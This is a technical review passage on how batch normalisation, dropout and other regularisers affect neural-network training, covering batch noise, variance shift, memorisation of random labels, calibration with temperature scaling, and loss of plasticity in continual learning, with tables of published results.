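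Changing the batch size also changes the noise in the gradient, so experiments that vary it cannot isolate the noise in the means and variances. In 2023 Kosson and colleagues kept the batch size at 256 and the learning rate the same within each comparison. They first tried ghost batch normalisation, which splits the mini-batch into smaller groups and normalises each separately, but still computes the gradient from all 256 images.

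Ghost batch normalisation increases a mismatch between training and testing. In training, each example contributes to the mean and variance that normalise it, and it contributes more in a smaller group. At test time it contributes nothing, because the network uses stored averages, so the normalised values follow a different distribution. Kosson and colleagues avoided most of this mismatch with a method they called ghost noise injection, which normalises over all 256 images in the mini-batch and then adds the noise of a smaller group. For each image, they drew a random group of images, computed its mean and standard deviation, and shifted and scaled the image's activations according to how these differed from the mini-batch's.

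| Normalisation | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 images | 77.10% | 77.43% |
| Groups of 16 | 78.20% | 76.90% |
| Groups of 64 | – | 77.48% |
| All 256 images, plus noise from groups of 16 | 78.84% | 77.62% |
| All 256 images, plus noise from groups of 64 | – | 77.98% |

The CIFAR-100 accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.26 points, so the gain of 1.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet, normalising in groups of 16 lowered accuracy, but adding noise from groups of that size did not. The mismatch between training and test can therefore cancel the benefit of the noise. However, the ImageNet differences are small, and the table does not include their spread.

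Kosson and colleagues found that noise in the mean and noise in the standard deviation each improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, and that using both worked best. Noise drawn from the theoretical distributions helped less than noise from real groups of images, perhaps because only the noise from real groups varies between channels in the right way. They also tried four kinds of dropout, which did about as well as the theoretical noise but worse than ghost batch normalisation.

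These results mostly show that adding more noise helps. They do not prove that the weak noise of a 256-image mini-batch already does. Networks without batch noise are a better test. In 2023 ghost noise raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a residual network without normalisation layers from 84.3 to 86.2 per cent. The noise helps less when another regulariser already limits overfitting. When the training images were also randomly flipped and cropped, accuracy rose only from 93.6 to 94.2 per cent.

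### Higher learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues tested the other explanation in 2018 by training a network with batch normalisation at the low learning rate it needed without batch normalisation. They trained their 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, starting the learning rate at 0.0001, 0.003 or 0.1, and averaged the results over five runs. All runs used mini-batches of 128 images, the same weight decay and the same random flips and crops. They trained for longer at the lower rates, until learning levelled off.

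At a learning rate of 0.0001, the normalised network did no better on test images than the unnormalised one. It also overfitted more than at 0.1, with a much larger gap between training and test accuracy. The results at 0.003 lay in between. Most of the improvement in test accuracy therefore came from the higher learning rate, which batch normalisation made possible.

Bjorck and colleagues explain this by the noise in the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $m$, the average squared error of one step is at most

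$$\frac{\eta^2 K}{m},$$

where $K$ measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. If we cut the learning rate to a tenth, we need about ten times as many steps to move the weights equally far. The squared errors of independent steps add up, so the total over that distance is proportional to $\eta K/m$. Raising the rate tenfold therefore adds about as much noise as using a tenth of the examples per step.

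They suggest that this noise steers training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and that such minima generalise better. Their experiment measures the effect of the learning rate but does not test this explanation for it.

The same pattern appears in networks without batch noise. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) introduced group normalisation, which computes means and variances separately for each image, over groups of channels. Instance normalisation computes them over each channel separately, and layer normalisation over all channels together. Bjorck and colleagues (2018) measured the following test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

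| Learning rate | Group normalisation | Instance normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.4% |
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.003 | 90.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.0001 | 84.5% | 81.4% | 85.1% |

With group and instance normalisation, accuracy fell steadily as the learning rate fell. Layer normalisation did best at 0.01, not at the highest rate. Since none of these methods uses the other images in a batch, the random choice of those images cannot explain the benefit of a higher rate.

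### Noise or learning rate

The two explanations are compatible, and each has support from an experiment that held the other factor roughly constant. Kosson and colleagues changed the noise at a fixed learning rate, while Bjorck and colleagues changed the learning rate at a fixed batch size. Batch normalisation did not help at the lowest learning rate, which suggests that the noise from mini-batches of 128 was not enough on its own. But that noise is fairly weak, and Kosson and colleagues got their best CIFAR-100 result with the stronger noise from groups of 16.

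In 2018, Wu and He compared batch and group normalisation by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same learning rate and 32 images on each graphics processor (GPU). Group normalisation reached a lower training error than batch normalisation but a higher validation error, 24.1 against 23.6 per cent. We would expect this if batch normalisation reduced overfitting by making the training set harder to fit. Wu and He attribute the difference to the noise from random batch sampling, which group normalisation lacks, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

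Judging by these figures, the noise adds between about half a point and two points of accuracy. The learning rate can matter much more, as the fall from 93.1 to 84.5 per cent for group normalisation shows, but only where a network could not train at a high rate without normalisation. In Bjorck and colleagues' experiments, a 32-layer residual network could train at a rate of 0.1 without it. For a network like that, the noise may matter more than the learning rate.

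### Very small mini-batches

The noise stops helping when the mini-batch is too small. With only two examples, batch normalisation always turns a fully connected unit's two pre-activations into −1 and 1, however far apart they are, so the output shows only which was larger. At test time, normalising with the stored averages preserves the distance between them, so the next layer receives values unlike those in training. A convolutional layer loses less information because it normalises over many positions per image.

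In 2018 Wu and He measured how much this matters by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, with fewer images per GPU each time. Each GPU computed its own means and variances. The table gives the validation errors.

| Images per GPU | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

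The learning rate was lowered in proportion to the batch size for both batch and group normalisation. The error stayed the same with group normalisation, so neither the lower rate nor the smaller batch explains why batch normalisation failed. *Batch Group Normalization* (2020) similarly reports an error of 33.5 per cent (66.5 per cent accuracy) for ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and a batch size of 2.

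Small mini-batches are common when images are large, because few fit in a GPU's memory. Wu and He note that object-detection systems often used only one or two images per GPU. These systems therefore kept the stored means and variances fixed during training, which removed both the harmful noise and any benefit from it.

### Matching batch normalisation without using it

If batch normalisation acts as a regulariser, a network without it should need more regularisation from elsewhere. Two papers support this. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021) presents a design for residual networks without normalisation layers. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) extends the design to larger mini-batches and higher accuracy. Together, the two papers replace each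 benefit of batch normalisation with a separate method.

| Benefit of batch normalisation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Keeps the output of each residual block small compared with its shortcut | Fixed scaling factors |
| Removes the positive average that ReLU adds | Weight standardisation |
| Allows high learning rates with large mini-batches | Adaptive gradient clipping |
| Adds noise that reduces overfitting | Dropout, stochastic depth and stronger data augmentation |

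With the scaling factors, block $l$ computes

$$a^{(l+1)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,f_l\big(a^{(l)}/\beta_l\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 0.2 and $\beta_l$ is the standard deviation that $a^{(l)}$ should have at the start of training. If $f_l$ preserves the variance of its input, each block adds $\alpha^2=0.04$ to the variance. Starting from 1, it reaches only 3 after 50 blocks.

Weight standardisation subtracts the mean from each unit's incoming weights, divides them by their standard deviation, and scales the result by a constant that depends on the number of inputs and the activation function. Without it, a unit whose weights have a positive average would receive a positive offset on every example, because ReLU activations are never negative. These offsets would build up from layer to layer.

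Adaptive gradient clipping limits the gradient $g_j$ for the weights $w_j$ entering unit $j$ relative to the size of those weights:

$$g_j\leftarrow\tau\,\frac{\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\,g_j\qquad\text{if }\ \frac{\lVert g_j\rVert}{\lVert w_j\rVert}>\tau.$$

Brock and colleagues used $\tau=0.01$ and a peak learning rate of 1.6, so without momentum, a single step could change a unit's weights by at most 1.6 per cent of their norm. With mini-batches of 4,096 images, training at this learning rate was stable only if clipping covered all four stages of the network.

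None of these three methods adds noise, and Brock and colleagues reported in 2021 that their networks overfitted dramatically without explicit regularisation. Changing the weight decay or the rate of stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole residual blocks during training, did not help as the networks grew. They therefore raised the dropout rate from 0.2 in the smallest network to 0.5 in the largest. They also used stronger data augmentation, which distorts training images or mixes them together. The augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.3 to 83.6 per cent for the smallest network and from 82.7 to 85.7 per cent for one with four times as many blocks.

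With all these additions, the networks slightly outperformed versions of the same designs that used batch normalisation. The batch-normalised versions also took 20 to 40 per cent longer to train. Explicit regularisers can therefore replace whatever regularisation batch normalisation provides.

This regularisation can be a disadvantage when data are plentiful. In 2021 Brock and colleagues trained residual networks with 50 to 200 layers on 300 million labelled images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. At the lowest image resolution, the networks without batch normalisation were 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than those with it. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation limited how well the networks could fit the larger data set. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the networks differed in more than the noise that batch normalisation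 adds. Dropout similarly hurts language models that are trained on each text only once.

But removing normalisation does not always increase overfitting. When Chen and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with Derf in transformers, the models did at least as well on new data. The result may differ from that of Brock and colleagues because layer normalisation, unlike batch normalisation, does not add batch noise.

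### Batch normalisation instead of dropout

Ioffe and Szegedy claimed in 2015 that a network with batch normalisation can often use less dropout or none. Their original Inception network used dropout at a rate of 40 per cent. When they added batch normalisation and changed nothing else, its best accuracy on ImageNet was 72.7 per cent. When they also removed dropout and made the learning rate five times as high, it was 73.0 per cent.

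The network reached this accuracy without dropout, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing it, because Ioffe and Szegedy made several other changes at the same time, such as distorting the images less. Another of these changes, better shuffling, raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point by itself, which is more than the difference between 72.7 and 73.0. They state that removing dropout did not increase overfitting, but they published no run that changed only dropout.

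Their best result came from averaging six networks, some of which still used dropout at a rate of 5 or 10 per cent. Averaging benefits from differences between the networks, so the result does not show that dropout improved any single one.

Ioffe and Szegedy used mini-batches of 32, which make the batch noise fairly strong. Batch normalisation with larger mini-batches leaves more overfitting for dropout to reduce. In 2018 Luo and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 1,024 images. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each residual block substantially lowered the validation loss and raised accuracy. Whether batch normalisation can replace dropout therefore depends on the batch size, and presumably also on how much the network would overfit without either.

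### Why dropout can make the stored variances wrong

Adding dropout to a network with batch normalisation can also raise the error for a reason unrelated to too much regularisation. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to inverted dropout, which keeps the average of an activation the same in training and at test time, but not its variance.

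Suppose an activation $x$ has mean $c$ and variance $v$. Since dropout divides the activations it keeps by $p$, the average of the square in training is $(c^2+v)/p$, while the mean is still $c$. The variance is therefore

$$\text{in training: }\ \frac{c^2+v}{p}-c^2,\qquad\text{at test time: }\ v.$$

For $c=0$, $v=1$ and $p=0.5$, the variance is 2 in training and 1 at test time. A batch normalisation layer directly after dropout stores the training variance of 2. At test time it divides by $\sqrt2$ although the signal has a standard deviation of 1, so its output has a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. The next layers receive a weaker signal than they did in training, so their own stored variances are also wrong.

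A positive mean makes the mismatch worse. The ReLU of a standard normal variable has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Dropout at $p=0.5$ raises the variance to 0.841 in training, so the test variance is only 41 per cent of the stored value.

The problem is smaller when a layer of weights lies between dropout and batch normalisation, especially if the layer is wide. Dropout adds independent noise to each input, and these errors partly cancel in the sum. If the inputs are positively correlated and their weights tend to have the same sign, the signals reinforce each other, so the noise makes up a smaller share of the variance. With $d$ inputs of mean 0, a correlation of $\rho$ between them and an angle $\theta$ between the weight vector and the vector of all ones, Li and colleagues' formula becomes

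$$\frac{\text{test variance}}{\text{training variance}}=\frac{1+\rho\,(d\cos^2\theta-1)}{1/p+\rho\,(d\cos^2\theta-1)}.$$

In 2018, they measured an average $d\cos^2\theta$ on CIFAR-10 of 2.9 in a 110-layer residual network and 52.7 in a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many more channels. If $\rho$ were 0.1 and $p$ were 0.5, the ratio would be 0.54 in the 110-layer network and 0.86 in the Wide ResNet.

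### Error rates for different positions of dropout

In 2018 Li and colleagues tested dropout in four networks with batch normalisation. The 110-layer residual network and DenseNet are small, with 1.7 and 0.8 million weights, while ResNeXt and Wide ResNet have about 35 million each. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.5, averaged over five runs. For the "corrected" errors, Li and colleagues recomputed the stored means and variances on the training images with dropout switched off, without changing any weights.

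| Position of dropout | ResNet-110 | ResNeXt | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 5.02% | 3.77% | 3.97% | 4.72% |
| Directly before batch normalisation | 8.42% | 4.43% | 4.59% | 8.70% |
| Directly before batch normalisation, corrected | 6.42% | 3.96% | 4.20% | 6.82% |
| Before a convolutional layer | 5.85% | 4.09% | 3.81% | 5.63% |
| Before a convolutional layer, corrected | 5.77% | 3.93% | 3.71% | 5.29% |
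| After the last batch normalisation | 5.03% | 3.78% | 3.84% | 4.87% |

Dropout was most harmful when placed directly before batch normalisation, and it harmed the small networks far more than the wide ones. Both results agree with the calculation. With the same weights, the two small networks also misclassified many training images in test mode that they had classified correctly in training mode. Overfitting cannot explain these errors, because they occurred on training images.

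Wrong stored means and variances explain more than half of the damage in ResNet-110. Dropout directly before batch normalisation raised the network's error by 3.4 points, and correcting the stored values removed 2.0 of them. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 23.7 to 32.5 per cent, and the correction brought it down to 26.6. The remaining damage may have occurred because dropping half the units was too much for such small networks.

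Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, had already described this mismatch and corrected the stored variances in the same way. Their networks set records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without data augmentation. In Li and colleagues' later tests, the Wide ResNet with corrected values and dropout before a convolutional layer also had a lower error than the one without dropout, at 3.71 against 3.97 per cent.

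### Where to put dropout

Li and colleagues recommend applying dropout only after the last batch normalisation layer, where it cannot affect any stored variance. This avoided the damage but brought only small gains. In 2018 a dropout rate of 0.2 just before the softmax lowered the ImageNet error by about 0.2 percentage points in three large networks, for example from 21.70 to 21.48 per cent in ResNet-200. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.1 lowered DenseNet's error from 22.58 to 21.86 per cent, while a rate of 0.5 raised it to 23.49 per cent.

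Li and colleagues also tried milder noise that can stay between normalisation layers. It multiplies each activation by $1+r$, where $r$ is a random number between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. For activations with mean 0, the ratio of test to training variance is $3/(3+\beta^2)$, which is 0.997 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.92 for $\beta=0.5$. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 already lowers the ratio to 0.9. With the milder noise, the best errors were up to 0.3 points lower than without it, although they chose $\beta$ using the same test results.

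Later experiments suggest that the advice is too strict for low dropout rates. Luo and colleagues applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each residual block, so further batch normalisation layers followed it, and it still helped with large mini-batches. They point out that the dropout layers were a whole block apart, which may have limited the mismatch. In 2023 Kosson and colleagues also got some improvement from dropout inside the residual blocks, although batch noise worked better.

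Transformers with layer or RMS normalisation avoid the problem, because they have no stored variances for dropout to distort.

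## What neither method prevents

With dropout and batch normalisation, a large network can still memorise wrong labels and assign far too much probability to its predictions. If its task keeps changing, it can also gradually lose the ability to learn as its weights grow and its units saturate.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on data whose labels they had replaced with random ones. Such labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. A small version of Inception with 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy stayed at chance, about 10 per cent. They used the same learning rate and other settings as for the true labels, and training took only a few times as long.

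The network memorised every random label both with and without batch normalisation. On the true labels, with no other regulariser, batch normalisation raised test accuracy from 82.0 to 85.8 per cent.

Weight decay did not stop the Inception network or the fully connected ones from fitting the random labels either, although a small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also tried dropout and data augmentation. The table gives their 2016 results for a larger Inception network.

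| Regularisers | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Weight decay | 67.2% | 87.8% |
| Weight decay and dropout | – | 91.2% |
| Data augmentation | 73.0% | – |
| All three | 77.8% | – |

The regularisers clearly helped with the true labels, but the network still memorised 91 per cent of more than a million random labels when trained with both weight decay and dropout. That share was higher than with weight decay alone, though these seem to be single runs and the difference may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisers can improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

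A network can memorise labels with relatively few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any target values for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For their CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as their small Inception network has.

The proof arranges the examples along a line and gives each one a hidden unit that switches on just before it. We can choose the output weights one at a time, so that each unit corrects the output for the next example. Suppose three examples lie at 1, 2 and 3, and the units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. For the targets 1, 1 and 1, the output weights are 2, −4 and 4. For 1, −1 and 1, they are 2, −8 and 16, which triples their norm from 6 to 18. In this construction, less regular labels need larger weights that partly cancel.

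Dropout penalises such cancelling weights, but a wide network can still memorise a label by spreading it across many units. If 100 units each add the same small amount to the score of the memorised class, dropout at $p=0.5$ nearly always keeps between 35 and 65 of them, and the prediction stays the same.

### How far dropout slows memorisation

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for regularisers that hinder memorisation without hindering learning. They trained a convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using either true or random labels, at many strengths of each regulariser. Dropout did best among the single methods, ahead of weight decay and random noise. It lowered training accuracy on random labels while leaving validation accuracy on true labels nearly unchanged. Combining dropout with adversarial training,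 which adds images altered slightly to mislead the network, worked even better.

In that comparison, each network was trained on only true or only random labels, whereas a real data set usually contains mostly correct labels and a few wrong ones. Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures in which 20 to 80 per cent of the labels were random, but did not compare regularisers on them. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training examples, then fell as they memorised the random labels. Networks thus tend to learn general patterns first. Because dropout slows memorisation, it may leave more time to stop training before validation accuracy falls.

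*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) introduced example-tied dropout, which assigns each training example a fixed set of units instead of a random mask. All of these units are removed at test time. With 10 per cent random labels on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, this method confined much of the memorisation to those units. Networks with standard dropout at the same sparsity could still fit the mislabelled examples.

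Recent work does not suggest that memorisation has become harder. In 2026, Nakatsuka and Kubo protected small networks from downward drift, and these networks memorised 200 sets of random labels in a row. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the random-label experiments as evidence that good generalisation does not depend on regularisers, and asks why a perfect fit to the training data so often does no harm.

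### Overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence, for example, 80 per cent should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

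Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Depth, width, weight decay and batch normalisation were important influences on calibration. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and that calibration could worsen even while classification error fell.

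The growth of the scores explains how calibration and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, raising its confidence towards 100 per cent lowers the training loss, because its accuracy on those examples is 100 per cent. The loss does not measure how often the network is wrong on new examples.

When the score margin of the earlier classifier grows from 2.2 to 6.9, its accuracy on 100 test examples rises from 88 to 91 per cent, but its confidence rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent. Its calibration error therefore grows from 2 to about 9 percentage points.

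Batch normalisation usually does not limit the growth of the output layer's weights, and dropout allows unlimited growth on some data sets. Weight decay limits the growth but does not match the network's confidence to its accuracy. In the one-weight classifier, a penalty with $\lambda=0.001$ stops the weight at 4.7, which still gives a confidence of 99.1 per cent on every training example, whatever the accuracy on new data.

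### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a simple correction after training worked surprisingly well on most data sets. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a value below 1 does the opposite. We keep the weights fixed and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a validation set. Dividing all the scores by the same $T$ preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

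For the later classifier in the example, the best temperature is about 3.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Score margin | Confidence | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 88% | 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Later in training | 91% | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.62 |
| Later, with $T=3$ | 91% | 2.3 | 90.9% | 0.30 |

After the correction, the later classifier has a lower test loss than the earlier one. Its higher loss before the correction came entirely from the size of its scores. Dividing the scores by 3 has the same effect as dividing the output layer's weights and biases by 3, so temperature scaling reverses some of the weight growth without retraining the network.

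*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation models were consistently underconfident on data similar to their training data and better calibrated on data that differed. The training objective may be part of the reason. For example, if a two-class network is trained with label smoothing and a target of 0.95 for the correct class, and it is right 99 per cent of the time, its loss is lowest when it reports about 94 per cent confidence. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 can correct this underconfidence.

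*Safety-Flag* (2026) found the opposite problem in language models used to moderate content. All the general-purpose models it tested were substantially overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A temperature of 9 lowers the confidence of a yes-or-no decision with a score difference of 9 from 99.99 to 73 per cent. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

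These results do not contradict those of *Beyond Overconfidence*, because the models and tasks differ, but they mean that we have to measure a model's calibration on its actual task. We also cannot use temperature scaling to identify which predictions are wrong. *Safety-Flag* examined what happens when a human reviews the least confident decisions. Temperature scaling keeps the decisions in the same order of confidence, so the reviewer would receive the same cases.

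### Loss of plasticity

Many networks have to keep learning as their data change. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, its own improvement changes the data it collects. A network has lost plasticity if it learns a new task less well than a network of the same design with fresh random weights. This differs from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks and still be unable to learn new ones. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the loss of plasticity on task $T$ as

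$$C_T\big(\theta_{\text{continued}}\big)-C_T\big(\theta_{\text{fresh}}\big),$$

where $C_T$ is the average loss on the task, and both sets of parameters are those reached after training on it. A positive value means that the earlier tasks have made learning harder.

Dohare and colleagues introduced Continual ImageNet, a common test for loss of plasticity, in 2024. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) describes it as a long sequence of tasks in which a network learns to distinguish two randomly chosen ImageNet classes, then moves on to another pair. The tasks are about equally difficult, so a steady fall in accuracy indicates this loss. According to Nakatsuka and Kubo, Dohare and colleagues observed that units in such networks died, weights grew and activations varied in fewer independent directions. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets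 units that contribute little.

### Weight growth without a simple link to plasticity

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, studied how a change of task harms a network. They trained a small network to memorise random labels on MNIST, then shuffled the labels. The network now assigned high probability to wrong labels, so the gradients were large, and the first updates often moved a unit's pre-activations in the same direction for all inputs. The number of dead units rose sharply, then partly recovered as the network began to fit the new labels.

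Sudden label changes did more damage than gradual ones in Lyle and colleagues' 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, which kept the total number of changes the same. Changing 1 per cent of the labels at a time hardly affected learning, while changing 10 per cent at a time made performance decline much faster.

They then trained several kinds of network on random labels that kept changing, for 15 million steps. All of the networks lost plasticity as their weights grew, but the final weight norm was not a reliable guide to how much a network had lost. In networks without normalisation, the weights grew quickly and then levelled off, because saturated units stopped passing back the gradients that would have enlarged the weights further. Networks with normalisation kept passing gradients, so their weights continued to grow while their performance slowly declined. A network with moderate weights may therefore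 learn less well than one with larger weights, even if weight growth harmed both.

Lyle and colleagues found that the most effective remedy combined layer normalisation with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared weight norm). When they tested this combination in 2024 on sequences of 20 CIFAR-10 tasks, the networks tended to become more accurate over time. In reinforcement learning, layer normalisation helped modestly, but L2 penalties and batch normalisation interfered with learning. Klein and colleagues likewise conclude that general regularisers often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

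### Dead and duplicated units

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2025) proves that gradient descent can become trapped in two ways. A unit that is saturated on every input receives no gradient, so it does not change. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they remain copies of each other. A layer with many such pairs has fewer distinct units than its width suggests.

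Joudaki and colleagues studied how networks reach these states by training four kinds of network on 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each task had five new classes and lasted 500 steps. They counted a unit as dead if its output was practically zero on more than 95 per cent of examples, and as duplicated if its activations were almost proportional to another unit's. Dead and duplicated units both became more common as training accuracy fell. Batch or layer normalisation reduced their number and generally kept the activations more varied.

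Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, doubled their width by copying every unit, and continued training. With plain stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the copies stayed identical, and normalisation did not separate them. Dropout separated them because a random mask often removes one copy and keeps the other, which gives them different gradients.

This success did not carry over to Joudaki and colleagues' experiments with a slowly changing task, in which a network predicted a number from a string of bits, some of which flipped from time to time. They describe the effect of dropout there as mixed or even harmful, and suggest that it may prevent a network from consolidating what it has just learned. Dropout can therefore break up identical units without reliably preserving the network's ability to learn.

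### Batch-normalised networks over 500 tasks

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) found that batch normalisation can keep units from dying while the network still loses plasticity. They trained networks with Adam on 500 tasks of Continual ImageNet and 500 of Permuted MNIST, which rearranges the digits' pixels differently for each task. The table gives the accuracy of a freshly initialised network minus that of the continuing one, averaged over tasks 400 and 500, and the share of dead units in the last hidden layer after task 500.

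| Network | Gap, Continual ImageNet | Dead units | Gap, Permuted MNIST | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 28.2 points | 90.0% | 8.1 points | 80.0% |
| Batch normalisation | 11.0 points | 0% | 9.3 points | 16.5% |
| Layer normalisation | 17.8 points | 83.5% | 10.5 points | 26.5% |
| No normalisation, L2 penalty | −6.9 points | 30.7% | −4.3 points | 32.1% |

On Continual ImageNet, batch normalisation prevented dead units in the last hidden layer and more than halved the gap, but 11 points remained. On Permuted MNIST, it reduced the number of dead units but not the gap. Networks with an L2 penalty learned new tasks better than fresh networks, although nearly a third of their last-layer units were dead. Their advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because Nakatsuka and Kubo tuned the penalty and learning rate for these networks but used a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for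 the normalised ones.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Joudaki and colleagues, who compared networks with and without normalisation rather than continuing networks with fresh ones. Their normalised networks could have had fewer dead units and still have lost some plasticity. Their sequence was also shorter, with 40 tasks instead of 500.

Robine and colleagues used the same Continual ImageNet benchmark and found that a network with batch normalisation stayed accurate. Their network also had an L2 penalty, which may explain the difference. Without a penalty, the weights before a batch normalisation layer keep growing, and the effective learning rate falls. If the norm grows under Adam as the square root of the number of training steps, and all tasks are equally long, the norm after 500 tasks is about 3.5 times as large as after 40, so each step rotates the weight vector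 less than a third as far. A fresh network starts with small weights, so its effective learning rate is higher.

This explanation agrees with the slow decline that Lyle and colleagues saw in normalised networks as their weights grew. However, Nakatsuka and Kubo did not investigate the cause, except to test whether the learned shift $\beta$ was responsible, since it can still push pre-activations down after normalisation. Fixing $\beta$ at zero widened the gaps to 12.9 and 12.2 points. Holding the weight norm constant in the same batch-normalised networks would test more directly whether weight growth slows them down.
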